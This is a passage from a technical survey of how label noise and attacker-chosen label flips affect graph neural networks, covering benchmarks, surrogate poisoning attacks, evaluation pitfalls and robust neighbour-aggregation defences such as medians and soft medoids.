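NoisyGL, by Wang and colleagues (2024), was the first broad benchmark for this problem. Earlier papers had used different datasets, training sets and corruption rates, so readers couldn't compare their results. NoisyGL runs GCN and 17 defences on eight graphs under the same conditions, with errors in both the training and validation labels. The table gives GCN's mean accuracy on Cora over ten runs, in percent, with standard deviations.

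| Corruption rate | Uniform flips | Pair flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7 ± 0.5 | 80.7 ± 0.5 |
| 10% | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 76.4 ± 2.5 |
| 20% | 75.9 ± 1.5 | 73.1 ± 2.5 |
| 30% | 71.1 ± 4.4 | 65.4 ± 5.5 |
| 40% | 67.9 ± 3.7 | 54.0 ± 3.5 |
| 50% | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 44.2 ± 8.5 |

Under uniform flips, GCN loses 13 points of accuracy as the flip rate rises from 0% to 40%, and another 13 from 40% to 50%. This steeper drop begins far below the 86% limit for seven classes, as one would expect with 20 labels per class. At 50% pair flips, half the labelled nodes in each class have the true label and half have the partner class's label. A model that chose between the two at random would get about half its clean accuracy, or 40%, which is close to GCN's 44%.

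The results also vary much more between runs once some labels are wrong, because they depend on which nodes are mislabelled. With a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the mean of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a defence's two-point lead over GCN at 50% flips may be due to chance.

### Why pair flips do more harm

Uniform flips partly cancel out because they push the weights towards different classes, while pair flips all push them towards the same class. Wang and colleagues add that message passing makes neighbouring nodes' vectors similar, so a whole neighbourhood can switch to the partner class together.

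Their measurements on Cora support this. At a corruption rate of 50%, GCN reproduces 76% of the wrong training labels under uniform flips and 93% under pair flips. The type of error made little difference on two other sparse citation networks, where GCN memorises nearly all the wrong labels in either case. The share rises from 96% to 99% on Citeseer and from 90% to 91% on Pubmed.

Pair flips still do more harm there. In Kumar and Hemachandra's 2026 experiments, GCN scored 83.9% on Pubmed at 40% uniform flips and 72.9% at 40% pair flips, so memorisation alone can't explain the difference. Memorised errors seem to do more damage to other nodes when they all favour the same class. In the five-label example, the true class wins 75% of the time at 50% uniform flips but only 50% at 50% pair flips. Ambiguous nodes widen the gap, because pair flips at rates as low as 25% can give the partner class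 the lead there.

### Newer results for GCN

Three more recent papers measure the same decline. *PASTA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests GCN as a baseline for a defence that gives each node several candidate labels. It uses the standard 140 training labels on Cora, while *EDN*, the 2025 study of edge-dependent errors, uses 172 per class, or 1,204 in total. The fourth row of the table comes from Kumar and Hemachandra (2026). All figures are GCN's accuracy on Cora in percent.

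| Experiment | Uniform 20% | Uniform 40% | Uniform 50% | Pair 20% | Pair 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 75.9 | 67.9 | 54.4 | 73.1 | 54.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 74.8 | 61.5 | – | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| *EDN* | 79.1 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 75.8 | 56.9 |
| Kumar and Hemachandra | 85.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

For GCN with 140 labels, the results of Liu and colleagues are close to the 2024 curve except at 40% uniform flips, where their result is six points lower. They also tested 60% uniform flips, which reduced GCN to 36.1%.

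The last two rows differ by more than 21 points at 50% uniform flips, although both come from the same two researchers and from GCNs with one hidden layer of 16 units. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers added label errors only to the training data and stopped training when the validation results no longer improved. Stopping early can keep a network from memorising wrong labels, especially if the validation labels are correct. This may explain much of the gap, though the researchers did not isolate the cause.

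The gap between the two GCNs is smaller under pair flips, at about six points when 40% of labels are corrupted. This fits the theory, since more labels and better stopping help errors cancel out when they fall in many directions, but help less when the errors all fall in the same direction. An undefended GCN can look fragile or fairly robust depending on how it is trained.

The decline also depends on the graph. In the 2026 experiments, as uniform flips rose from 10% to 50%, GCN's score fell from 85.0% to 81.8% on Pubmed, from 91.1% to 81.9% on Amazon-Photo, and from 75.2% to 57.1% on DBLP, an academic collaboration network.

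### What adding more labels achieves

Markov's thesis examines whether adding labels closes the gap between clean and corrupted training. It uses ChebNet, a relative of GCN whose layers can reach beyond direct neighbours. The training set ranges from five labels to 640 on Cora and 1,280 on Pubmed, with a fixed share flipped and the validation labels kept correct. At corruption rates of 30% and 50%, the gap in test cross-entropy widens as labels are added. Markov concludes that label errors worsen performance and also mean that each new label improves it less.

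The gap in cross-entropy can widen without a wider gap in correct predictions, because cross-entropy also depends on the model's confidence. With unlimited labels and 30% uniform flips, a network that reproduces the recorded label frequencies gives the true class of an unambiguous node a probability of 70%. Its prediction is right, but its cross-entropy can't fall below $-\ln 0.7\approx0.36$. Training on correct labels can bring the cross-entropy of the same nodes towards zero, so the gap can grow even while the network classifies more nodes correctly.

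The thesis also reports macro-F1, which scores the predicted classes and weights each class equally. By this measure, the gap is smaller with the largest training set than with 40 labels. At 30% uniform flips, it falls from 10.7 to 9.4 points on Cora and from 14.8 to 5.8 on Pubmed. The widening therefore seems to concern confidence more than correct classification, at least for uniform flips.

Extra labels are a poor substitute for correct ones. On Cora, 640 labels with 50% uniform flips gave a macro-F1 of 60.7%, only 5.8 points higher than the 54.9% from 40 correct labels.

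### Edge-dependent errors

The *EDN* study tests five architectures at corruption rates from 5% to 50%: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, the graph isomorphism network and a graph transformer. For its edge-dependent errors, each edge is "noisy" with probability $\rho$, and one of three rules decides what happens to the labels at its ends:

- Under majority vote, a node's label changes if at least half of its edges are noisy.
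- Under veto, one noisy edge is enough, so a node with $d$ edges gets a wrong label with probability $1-(1-\rho)^d$.
- Under sequential flipping, every noisy edge changes the label again, and a later change can restore the true class.

The researchers choose $\rho$ separately for each rule and graph so that the expected share of wrong labels is the same, but the rules affect different nodes. For a rate of 25% on Cora, veto needs $\rho=0.081$, which gives a node with one edge an 8% chance of a wrong label and a node with 20 edges an 81% chance. Majority vote needs $\rho=0.263$, and the chances are 26% for a node with one edge and about 2% for a node with 20.

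Errors at well-connected nodes are more harmful. On Citeseer at a corruption rate of 45%, GCN scored 52.5% under uniform flips and 52.3% under majority vote, but 43.9% under veto and 45.6% under sequential flipping. GAT lost less, falling from 70.9% under uniform flips to 66.6% under veto. Errors that cluster on linked nodes may add to the damage, since they can leave a whole neighbourhood without a correct majority.

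GCN did significantly worse under veto than under ordinary flips in 32 of 60 comparisons across three graphs and ten corruption rates. However, the edge-dependent results at 15% nearly duplicate those at 10%, and those at 30% nearly duplicate those at 25%. For example, GCN's accuracy on Citeseer under majority vote is 65.34% at both 25% and 30%. The 15% and 30% results for these rules are therefore doubtful, and some of the significance tests use them. The results for ordinary uniform and pair flips don't show this pattern.

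### GAT compared with GCN

Under ordinary flips, the same study gives three different answers about attention. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over ten runs.

| Graph and network | Uniform 5% | Uniform 25% | Uniform 45% | Pair 5% | Pair 25% | Pair 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GCN | 73.9 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 76.5 | 74.6 | 70.9 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
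| Cora, GCN | 84.7 | 76.5 | 62.3 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 50.5 |
| Cora, GAT | 79.5 | 70.3 | 57.5 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 44.8 |
| Amazon-Photo, GCN | 86.8 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 86.7 | 77.0 | 44.2 |
| Amazon-Photo, GAT | 78.2 | 63.2 | 47.8 | 77.4 | 61.6 | 45.0 |

As uniform label flips rise from 5% to 45% on Citeseer, GAT loses six points while GCN loses 21, so GAT is far more resistant there. On Cora, GAT starts five points behind GCN and both lose about 22, so GAT is a weaker classifier on that dataset but no more sensitive to wrong labels. On Amazon-Photo, GAT loses 30 points and GCN loses 13.

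These contradictions probably result as much from the set-up as from attention. The paper states that it compares types of error, not architectures, and its networks differ in size. GCN has 16 hidden units, while GAT has eight attention heads of eight units each. A larger network can find better features, but it can also memorise more wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GCN and GAT on four graphs at 20%, 40% and 60% uniform flips and at 20% and 40% pair flips. GAT scored higher in 16 of the 20 cases, and its average lead across all 20 was 1.5 points. Most of that lead came from pair flips. At 40% pair flips, GAT led by 8.5 points on DBLP (68.7% to 60.2%), 4.4 on Amazon-Computers and 3.0 on Cora, and was level with GCN on Citeseer. Under uniform flips, the results ranged from GAT leading by 3.2 points to GAT trailing by 2.9.

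Kumar and Hemachandra's results on Cora follow the same pattern. GAT was within about two points of GCN at every rate of uniform flips up to 50%, but it led by 3.7 points at 30% pair flips and by 5.3 at 40%. They also tested GAT at 70% uniform flips, still below the theoretical limit, and it classified 56.8% of test nodes correctly.

For errors that depend on the individual node, Kim and colleagues found no advantage for GAT over GCN. GCN averaged 60.5% and GAT 59.9% on homophilous graphs, and on four small heterophilous graphs GCN averaged 38.2% and GAT 27.6%. Neither network was a good choice for those four, since a plain classifier that ignored the edges averaged 56.0% on them.

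### Can attention avoid misleading neighbours?

GAT can give some neighbours less weight, but it can't identify which ones are mislabelled, because a wrong label doesn't change a node's features. At best, it can learn to ignore neighbours whose features suggest a different class. That would help indirectly by making each node's smoothed features more typical of its own class, so its prediction would depend more on labelled nodes of that class.

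Whether GAT learns this depends on the labels. Take a single attention layer that outputs class scores directly. Let $s_j^c$ be the score for class $c$ in the vector that neighbour $j$ sends, and let $z_i^c=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j^c$ be the resulting score at node $i$. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss at node $i$ shows that training pushes the attention score $e_{ij}$ in proportion to

$$\alpha_{ij}\sum_c\big(\mathbb 1[\tilde y_i=c]-p_i(c)\big)\big(s_j^c-z_i^c\big),$$

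where $\mathbb 1[\tilde y_i=c]$ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all others. The first bracket is positive only for the recorded class, so a neighbour gains attention if its score for that class is above the average around the node. At a correctly labelled node, this favours neighbours of the same class. If a node of class A carries the label B, it favours neighbours that look like B.

All nodes share the attention parameters, so correct and incorrect labels can pull those parameters in different directions during training. While most labels are correct, their influence should be stronger, and GAT may learn to filter its neighbours. GAT's advantage should disappear as the corruption rate approaches the limit.

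The Citeseer results fit this account. Under pair flips, GAT's lead over GCN grows from 2.6 points at 5% to 11.0 at 35%, then shrinks to 4.1 at 50%. Under uniform flips, where the limit for six classes is 83%, the lead keeps growing and reaches 21 points at 50%. But GAT has no such lead on Cora or Amazon-Photo in the same study.

GAT was also the larger network on Citeseer, so test accuracy alone can't show that attention weights caused the difference there. A direct test would compare learned attention with fixed neighbour weights in networks of equal size, trained on the same flipped labels. The evidence so far supports a modest advantage for GAT at 30% to 40% pair flips on most of the homophilous graphs in the 2026 comparisons, and no consistent advantage under uniform flips.

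## Flips chosen by an attacker

Random errors do little harm when labels are plentiful. On the citation network OGBN-ArXiv, which has 90,941 training labels, Lingam and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 67.1% with 1% of the labels flipped at random and 66.9% with 5%. When they used an attack to choose the 5%, accuracy fell to 48.2%. An attacker can pick labels that influence many predictions and choose errors that reinforce one another instead of cancelling out.

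### The two-level problem

The attacker looks for the flips that leave the trained network with the highest test loss. If $Y_L$ stands for the correct training labels, $H$ for the labels after the flips and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the problem is

$$\max_{H}\ \mathcal L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta^*(H)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(H)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,H),$$

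and $H$ may differ from $Y_L$ at no more than $\varepsilon|V_L|$ nodes. It has two levels because the attacker's maximisation contains the victim's training, which is itself a minimisation. Checking one candidate $H$ takes a full training run, and 14 flips among 140 labels in seven classes allow more than $10^{29}$ candidates.

An exhaustive search for the worst flips is possible only on a tiny graph, so Lingam and colleagues cut 93 nodes in three classes out of Cora-ML, a 2,810-paper citation network related to Cora. With 19 training labels and two wrong classes for each, there are 38 possible single flips. The worst one changed about 5% of the training labels and reduced GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten splits of the nodes. The test set has only 55 nodes, so the 17-point loss amounts to about nine more errors, and some of it may reflect chance differences between the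 38 training runs.

In their main experiments, the attacker knows all features, edges and true labels, including those of the test nodes. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption suits a study of the worst case.

### Surrogate attacks

On larger graphs, attackers replace the network with a surrogate, a simpler model whose training has an exact solution. They usually choose the linear GCN described earlier. Its test scores are $F_U=QH$, where the influence matrix $Q$ does not depend on the labels, so the attacker no longer has to solve the inner training problem.

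Lingam and colleagues then minimise the total score that the test nodes give to their true classes. Flipping node $l$ from class $a$ to class $b$ changes this total by

$$c_l=\sum_{i:\,y_i=b}Q_{il}-\sum_{i:\,y_i=a}Q_{il}.$$

Suppose a labelled node of class A has a total influence of 3.0 on the test nodes of class A and 0.8 on those of class B. Flipping its label to B takes 3.0 from the scores of the A nodes and adds 0.8 to those of the B nodes, for a net change of −2.2. The changes from different flips add up, so if the new label of each node is fixed in advance, the attacker only has to compute this net change, $c_l$, for every labelled node and flip the $\varepsilon|V_L|$ nodes with the most negative values. If the attacker can also choose the new labels, a standard linear-programming solver finds the exact optimum, since allowing fractional labels doesn't change the solution, as Lingam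 and colleagues prove.

The solution is exact for the surrogate and its total score, but not for the number of wrong predictions. The total can fall because of test nodes that the model already misclassifies or still classifies correctly. Counting errors directly would require extra binary variables to record the highest-scoring class at each test node, which would make the problem much harder to solve on large graphs.

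A kernel surrogate works the same way, but replaces the smoothed features with the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer GCN, which includes the effect of the ReLU. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) also uses this kernel, but to prove which predictions are safe.

Lingam and colleagues also tried "meta" attacks, which use the actual GCN instead of a surrogate. The attacker trains the GCN for 15 steps, differentiates through all of these steps to see how each label affects the test loss, adjusts the flips and repeats. The search over flips is only approximate, and on average these attacks did less damage than those that solved the linear surrogate exactly.

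The attacker needs less information than it has in the main experiments. The linear attack worked almost equally well when a model's predictions replaced the true test labels. Lingam and colleagues also ran it without the real edges, on a graph that links each paper to the 20 papers with the most similar features. At a 10% budget, GCN then scored 74.8%, compared with 69.5% when the attacker knew the edges. At 30%, it scored 50.4% without the real edges and 47.5% with them.

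### Attacks from 2019 to 2022

Earlier attacks used similar shortcuts. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) attacked methods that spread labels over a graph of similar data points. On a two-class problem built from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, flipping two of 50 labels raised the error rate to about 50%, the level of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced LafAK, which uses the linear GCN as its surrogate but searches for flips by gradient descent, replacing the steps that have no gradient with smooth approximations. LafAK handles only two classes, so on other datasets it swaps labels between the two most common ones.

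*Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022) attacks label propagation instead of a neural network. The paper argues that some GNNs that separate aggregation from feature processing are equivalent to propagating labels and then training on the result. Its maximum-gradient attack measures how strongly each training label affects the propagation error, selects the labels with the largest gradients, and changes them all to the class with the highest index in the dataset. The method treats class indices as quantities, although their order is arbitrary.

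They tested budgets of up to 50% on several networks, including GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and APPNP. APPNP computes class scores from each node's own features, then spreads these scores over a wide neighbourhood by personalised PageRank. APPNP was the most robust network in their comparison, which they attribute to the larger neighbourhood. A linear GCN was more vulnerable than the others. An attack that used only node features worked about as well as LafAK.

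### Six errors in earlier evaluations

These results depend on how the researchers trained the victim network. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2023), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, identified five common errors, and their 2024 paper lists six:

- The validation set was much larger than the training set, for example 500 labels compared with 140. Anyone who really had 500 more labels would use most of them for training.
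- Papers gave no standard deviations over different splits of the nodes, although GNN accuracy varies widely between splits when labels are scarce.
- Researchers attacked only undefended models.
- Every class had the same number of training labels. A random sample of nodes would contain more labels from the common classes.
- The victim network kept its default settings, such as the learning rate, which earlier researchers had chosen for clean labels.
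- The attacker corrupted the training labels but left the validation labels correct.

The corrected set-up for Cora-ML has 280 labelled nodes, and the attacker can flip any of them within the budget. The defender doesn't know which labels are wrong, divides these nodes equally into training and validation sets, and tries 20 combinations of settings. Lingam and colleagues repeat this for ten splits. Tuning takes about 16 seconds per combination on an older graphics card.

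Switching to random splits weakened the attacks most, by up to 17 points. LafAK swaps labels between the two most common classes, and a random sample contains more correct labels from those classes. Tuning also helped the defender, especially at high corruption rates, and higher learning rates tended to give better recovery. Corrupting the validation labels made every attack stronger.

A separate experiment shows why clean validation labels are an unrealistic assumption. A defender with 20 correct validation labels per class could discard the suspect training labels and train on the validation labels alone, so an attack on the training labels would have no effect. GCN trained this way reaches 85.3% accuracy on Cora-ML, 75.6% on Citeseer and 82.4% on Pubmed.

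The table gives GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora-ML under the earlier and corrected evaluations. The "two-class linear" attack is the linear surrogate attack restricted to swaps between the two most common classes.

| Attack | Evaluation | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Earlier | 80.0 | 78.8 | 76.2 | 74.2 | – |
| Maximum-gradient | Earlier | 78.7 | 72.1 | 63.7 | 58.7 | – |
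| LafAK | Earlier | 66.4 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 55.9 | – |
| LafAK | Corrected | 76.4 | 74.0 | 67.5 | 63.5 | 52.8 |
| Meta | Earlier | 61.8 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 50.3 | – |
| Meta | Corrected | 79.8 | 73.4 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| Two-class linear | Earlier | 66.8 | 60.8 | 53.9 | 49.1 | – |
| Two-class linear | Corrected | 76.6 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 55.6 | 47.5 |

At a 5% budget, the meta attack leaves GCN 18 points more accurate under the corrected evaluation than under the earlier one. The attack drops from the strongest in the table to the weakest of the three with corrected results. Lingam and colleagues estimate that the earlier evaluation overstated the damage from LafAK, the strongest of the older attacks, by an average of about nine points on Cora-ML. That average covers GCN, GAT, APPNP and CPGCN, a GCN with a defence against flipped labels. The 2023 paper reports differences of up to 19.4 points. On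 Citeseer and Pubmed, however, LafAK did more damage at some budgets under the corrected evaluation.

All six errors affect the 2022 label-propagation attack. Liu, Huang and Yi state that they used default settings and stopped training according to the validation loss. They tested no defences, and their plots do not show how much results varied between runs. Lingam and colleagues also criticise the clean and oversized validation sets and the equal class sizes. Once they tuned the victim network, the maximum-gradient attack did no more harm than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15%. APPNP's lead in the 2022 comparison is weak evidence that wide neighbourhoods protect against chosen flips, since the default settings may have suited APPNP better.

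### Why flips between two classes can do more harm

In the corrected evaluation, attacks restricted to two classes were stronger on average than attacks that could use every class. The approximations must be the cause, because an attacker who can use every class can still choose any two-class attack, so an exact solution to the original problem would be at least as strong.

Lingam and colleagues found two such weaknesses on Cora-ML. The surrogate uses a least-squares loss, whereas the defender trains with cross-entropy. The middle columns of the table show how many points of accuracy the defender gains from this difference. The last two columns show an untuned GCN's accuracy, in percent, under the linear attack.

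| Budget | Gain from cross-entropy, two-class flips | Gain from cross-entropy, any class | Untuned GCN, two-class flips | Untuned GCN, any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0 | 1.8 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 6.0 | 65.5 | 59.1 |
| 20% | −0.8 | 8.4 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| 30% | −2.2 | 9.9 | 45.8 | 47.8 |

The unrestricted attack loses up to ten points of its effect when the defender uses a different loss, while the two-class attack loses almost nothing. Without tuning, the unrestricted attack does more harm at every budget except 30%, but tuning removes this advantage. Flips chosen from all classes thus seem to overfit to details of one particular model, and restricting them to two classes works like a regulariser.

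The attacker's objective may add to the problem. In the formula for $c_l$, the loss to class A is the same whatever the new label is, so the objective doesn't reward sending many flips to the same rival class. Flips do more harm when they all favour one rival, as pair flips do, and the two-class restriction forces them to do so.

The attack also concentrates the flips in a small part of the training set. If the 140 training labels of Cora-ML are divided equally among seven classes, two classes hold 40 of them. A budget of 15% of the whole training set allows 21 flips, enough to make more than half of the labels in these two classes wrong and exceed the 50% limit for pair flips. With random splits, the two most common classes have more labels, so the attacker needs a larger budget to exceed the limit.

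For random flips, Lingam and colleagues prove a related proposition, based on a formula from Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. Suppose that a wrong label can be any of $s$ classes with equal probability, and that a classifier trained on unlimited clean labels gives the true class an average probability of $m$. The formula approximates accuracy after training on flipped labels as

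$$\frac{m}{1+b^{\,(2m-1)(\varepsilon+\varepsilon/s-1)}},$$

where $b$ is a large constant. If $m$ is above one half, the exponent grows as $s$ falls, so accuracy is lowest at $s=1$, when each class has a single wrong label. The sharp drop comes at $\varepsilon=s/(s+1)$, which matches the limits given earlier for pair and uniform flips. If $m$ is below one half, the exponent changes sign and the argument no longer works.

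The proposition explains little about attacks with small budgets. With $m=0.9$ and $b=e^{50}$, the constant Oyen and colleagues use in their plots, random flips at a 30% rate barely reduce accuracy for any $s$. Lingam and colleagues leave flips chosen by an attacker to later work.

Oyen and colleagues show that label errors that depend on the features can cause damage well below these limits. By their analysis, a flip is most harmful when the point clearly belongs to its class and the new label is the most likely wrong class. Enough of these flips in one region create a new class boundary there. In their tests on artificial data with up to ten classes, this pattern significantly reduced a neural network's accuracy at corruption rates of 10% and 20%. Their data had no graph, but an attacker who poisons a group of similar nodes can exploit the same effect.

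Two-class flips do more damage than unrestricted flips on some datasets but not all. In Bissessur and colleagues' 2026 experiments, an unrestricted linear attack at 30% corruption reduced GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 35.6%, while a two-class kernel attack reduced it to 46.3%. On Citeseer and Pubmed, the two-class attack did more damage, by about 8 and 15 points. The attacks used different surrogates, so the number of classes may not be the only cause of these differences.

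### Results for standard and defended networks

Lingam and colleagues tested their strongest attacks on GCN, GAT, APPNP, CPGCN and RTGNN, with budgets from 5% to 30% on Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed. CPGCN adds a loss based on clusters in the graph, and RTGNN adds edges and is designed to correct suspicious labels. None of the five resisted the attacks. The two-class linear attack generally did more damage than the earlier attacks, by up to 13 points, even though the attacker computed the flips for a linear GCN rather than the network under attack.

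GAT is no safer than GCN when an attacker chooses the flips. Bissessur and colleagues, who used the same splits and a similar protocol, give exact accuracies for both under LafAK. The table shows these accuracies on Cora-ML as percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Clean labels | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 80.1 | 73.7 | 61.5 | 52.0 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 79.1 | 75.8 | 62.9 | 53.0 |

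GCN and GAT differ by at most two points, about the size of the standard deviations, and both lose around 30 points at a 30% budget. GCN's results are within about two points of Lingam and colleagues' corrected figures at 10%, 20% and 30%, which suggests that the evaluation is reproducible. GAT often has an advantage under pair flips, but it has none under these attacks, although LafAK also swaps labels between a fixed pair of classes. In the same experiments, CPGCN trailed GCN by 0.3 to 2.6 points at every budget.

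Accuracy under random flips is a poor guide to accuracy under attack, as RTGNN illustrates. *Robust Training of Graph Neural Networks via Noise Governance* (2022), which introduced RTGNN, reported that it scored 82.9% on Cora with 10% random pair flips and 72.1% with 40%, the latter almost 13 points above GCN. The experimenters corrupted the validation labels too, so clean validation labels do not explain these results. Yet Lingam and colleagues found that their attacks severely damaged RTGNN's performance at a budget of only 10%.

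In the 2026 experiments, RTGNN scored only 63.0% on Cora-ML with clean labels. The kernel attack at 10% reduced this to 58.9%, a loss of four points, while GCN lost 18. At 30%, RTGNN fell to 38.2%. GCN was more accurate at every budget of this attack, but at 10% this was mainly because RTGNN was already inaccurate with clean labels. Both studies found that RTGNN is not a reliable defence, but they differ on how much an attack at 10% harms it.

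A defence against corrupted features does not solve the problem either, which is unsurprising because wrong labels leave the features intact. Lingam and colleagues attacked AblationGCN, a network with proven robustness to changes in node features. Under the two-class linear attack on Cora-ML, it scored 71.8% at 5% corruption and 46.6% at 30% corruption, compared with 76.6% and 47.5% for GCN.

It is less clear whether a defender could spot the flips beforehand. Lingam and colleagues point out that the two-class linear attack barely changes homophily. At a 30% budget, the share of edges within a class falls from 0.82 to 0.77 on Cora-ML and from 0.84 to 0.83 on Pubmed. But the attacker can flip only 84 of the 2,810 nodes on Cora-ML and 36 of the 19,717 on Pubmed, too few to change the average over the whole graph much. A flipped node's label may still differ from its neighbours' labels.

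### What a corruption rate leaves out

On Cora-ML at a stated corruption rate of 10%, GCN scores 78.8% with random flips and 59.5% under the meta attack in the earlier evaluation. In the corrected evaluation at the same rate, it scores 73.4% under the same type of attack and 69.5% under the two-class linear attack. It scores 85.3% if the defender has 140 correct validation labels and trains on those instead.

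A claim that a defence tolerates 10% wrong labels is therefore incomplete without the type of flips, the amount of tuning and whether the validation labels were also corrupted. Unequal tuning can easily distort a comparison with GCN and GAT. If researchers tune their defence for corrupted labels but run GCN with its default settings, part of the apparent gain is accuracy that GCN would also have recovered with 20 tuning trials.

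Experiments measure accuracy only under the attacks they include. These studies choose flips using surrogates or approximate searches, so a better attack could reduce accuracy further. The uncertainty is greater for a new defence, because an attacker who knows how it works may choose different flips from those that most harm a linear GCN.

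## Medians, medoids and trimmed averages over neighbours

GCN and GAT combine neighbours by a weighted average in which every input has a positive weight, so one extreme vector can move the result without limit. Since 2020, several researchers have replaced that average with estimators from robust statistics, which a minority of extreme inputs can't move far. They designed these estimators mainly to counter false edges, which give a node the vectors of unrelated nodes. The estimators work fairly well for that purpose, but hardly anyone has tested them on wrong labels.

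### Five neighbours and one outlier

Suppose a node combines five input vectors whose values in one coordinate are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. The table shows how three averages change as outliers replace some of these values. The trimmed mean here drops the lowest and highest values and averages the other three.

| Values | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
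| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5, 9.0 | 2.68 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5, 900 | 180.88 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 9.0, 9.0 | 4.18 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 | 5.76 | 9.0 | 6.33 |

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad inputs that lets an attacker move it arbitrarily far. With five values, this takes one outlier for the mean, two for a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values, and three for the median, so their breakdown points are 20%, 40% and 60%. With many inputs, the median's breakdown point approaches one half, the highest possible value for a rule of this kind.

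### Median and trimmed mean

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, put both rules into a GCN. For each coordinate, the layer sorts the $n$ inputs (the neighbours and the node itself) as $h_{(1)}\le\dots\le h_{(n)}$. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if $n$ is even. The trimmed mean drops a share $\alpha$ at each end:

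$$a=\frac{1}{n-2\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\sum_{u=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor+1}^{n-\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}h_{(u)}.$$

The trimmed mean has a breakdown point of $(\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1)/n$, compared with $1/n$ for GCN's weighted mean. Both the trimmed mean and the median require sorting, or searching for the middle values, in every coordinate of every neighbourhood.

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.45 in their experiments. With ten inputs or fewer, this removes everything except the middle one or two values, so the trimmed mean equals the median. Most neighbourhoods in citation networks are that small, which explains why the two rules gave nearly identical results.

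Small neighbourhoods also limit the protection. If a node has one neighbour, the rule has two inputs, the node's own value and its neighbour's, and the median of two numbers is their mean. Adding one false edge makes three inputs, and the median still limits the effect of the bad one. Adding two false edges makes four inputs, half of them bad, and the median can then fail.

### Soft medoid

A coordinate-wise median can combine the first coordinate of one neighbour with the second of another. The medoid instead picks one whole input vector, the one with the smallest total distance to all the others. Picking a single vector blocks the training signal to the rest, so Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, introduced a smooth version, the soft medoid:

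$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\big)}.$$

Inputs far from the others get little weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how little. As $T$ approaches zero, the rule becomes the medoid, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the mean. In a GNN, the sums also include the edge weights.

For the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 9.0, the total distances to the other values are 9.4, 8.8, 8.7, 9.1 and 31.6. At $T=1$, the first four values get weights of 16%, 29%, 33% and 22%, the outlier's weight is almost zero, and the weighted average is 1.11.

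Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$ at every finite temperature. To see why, suppose all clean inputs are at zero and $m$ outliers are at distance $p$. Each outlier's weight, relative to a clean input's, is $\exp(-(n-2m)p/T)$. If the outliers are in the minority, this weight shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows, while the outlier grows only linearly, so their product goes to zero.

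The guarantee covers outliers at extreme distances, but moderate ones can still distort the aggregate. At $T=50$ the soft medoid of the same five values is 2.18, close to the mean of 2.68, although its breakdown point is still 60%.

The rule uses the distance between every pair of inputs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the neighbourhood size. To limit this, Geisler and colleagues kept only the 64 inputs with the largest edge weights, or 32 on Pubmed. A training pass on Cora-ML took 41 milliseconds, compared with 5 for GCN and 15 for GAT.

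### Soft median

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, removed the quadratic cost. They compute the coordinate-wise median $m$ first and then weight each input by its distance from $m$ alone:

$$a=\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x_i-m\|}{T\sqrt d}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For the five values above, $T=1$ gives 1.09. The breakdown point is the same as the soft medoid's, but the cost grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. This allowed them to run the defence on a citation graph with 111 million nodes.

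### Unbiased aggregation

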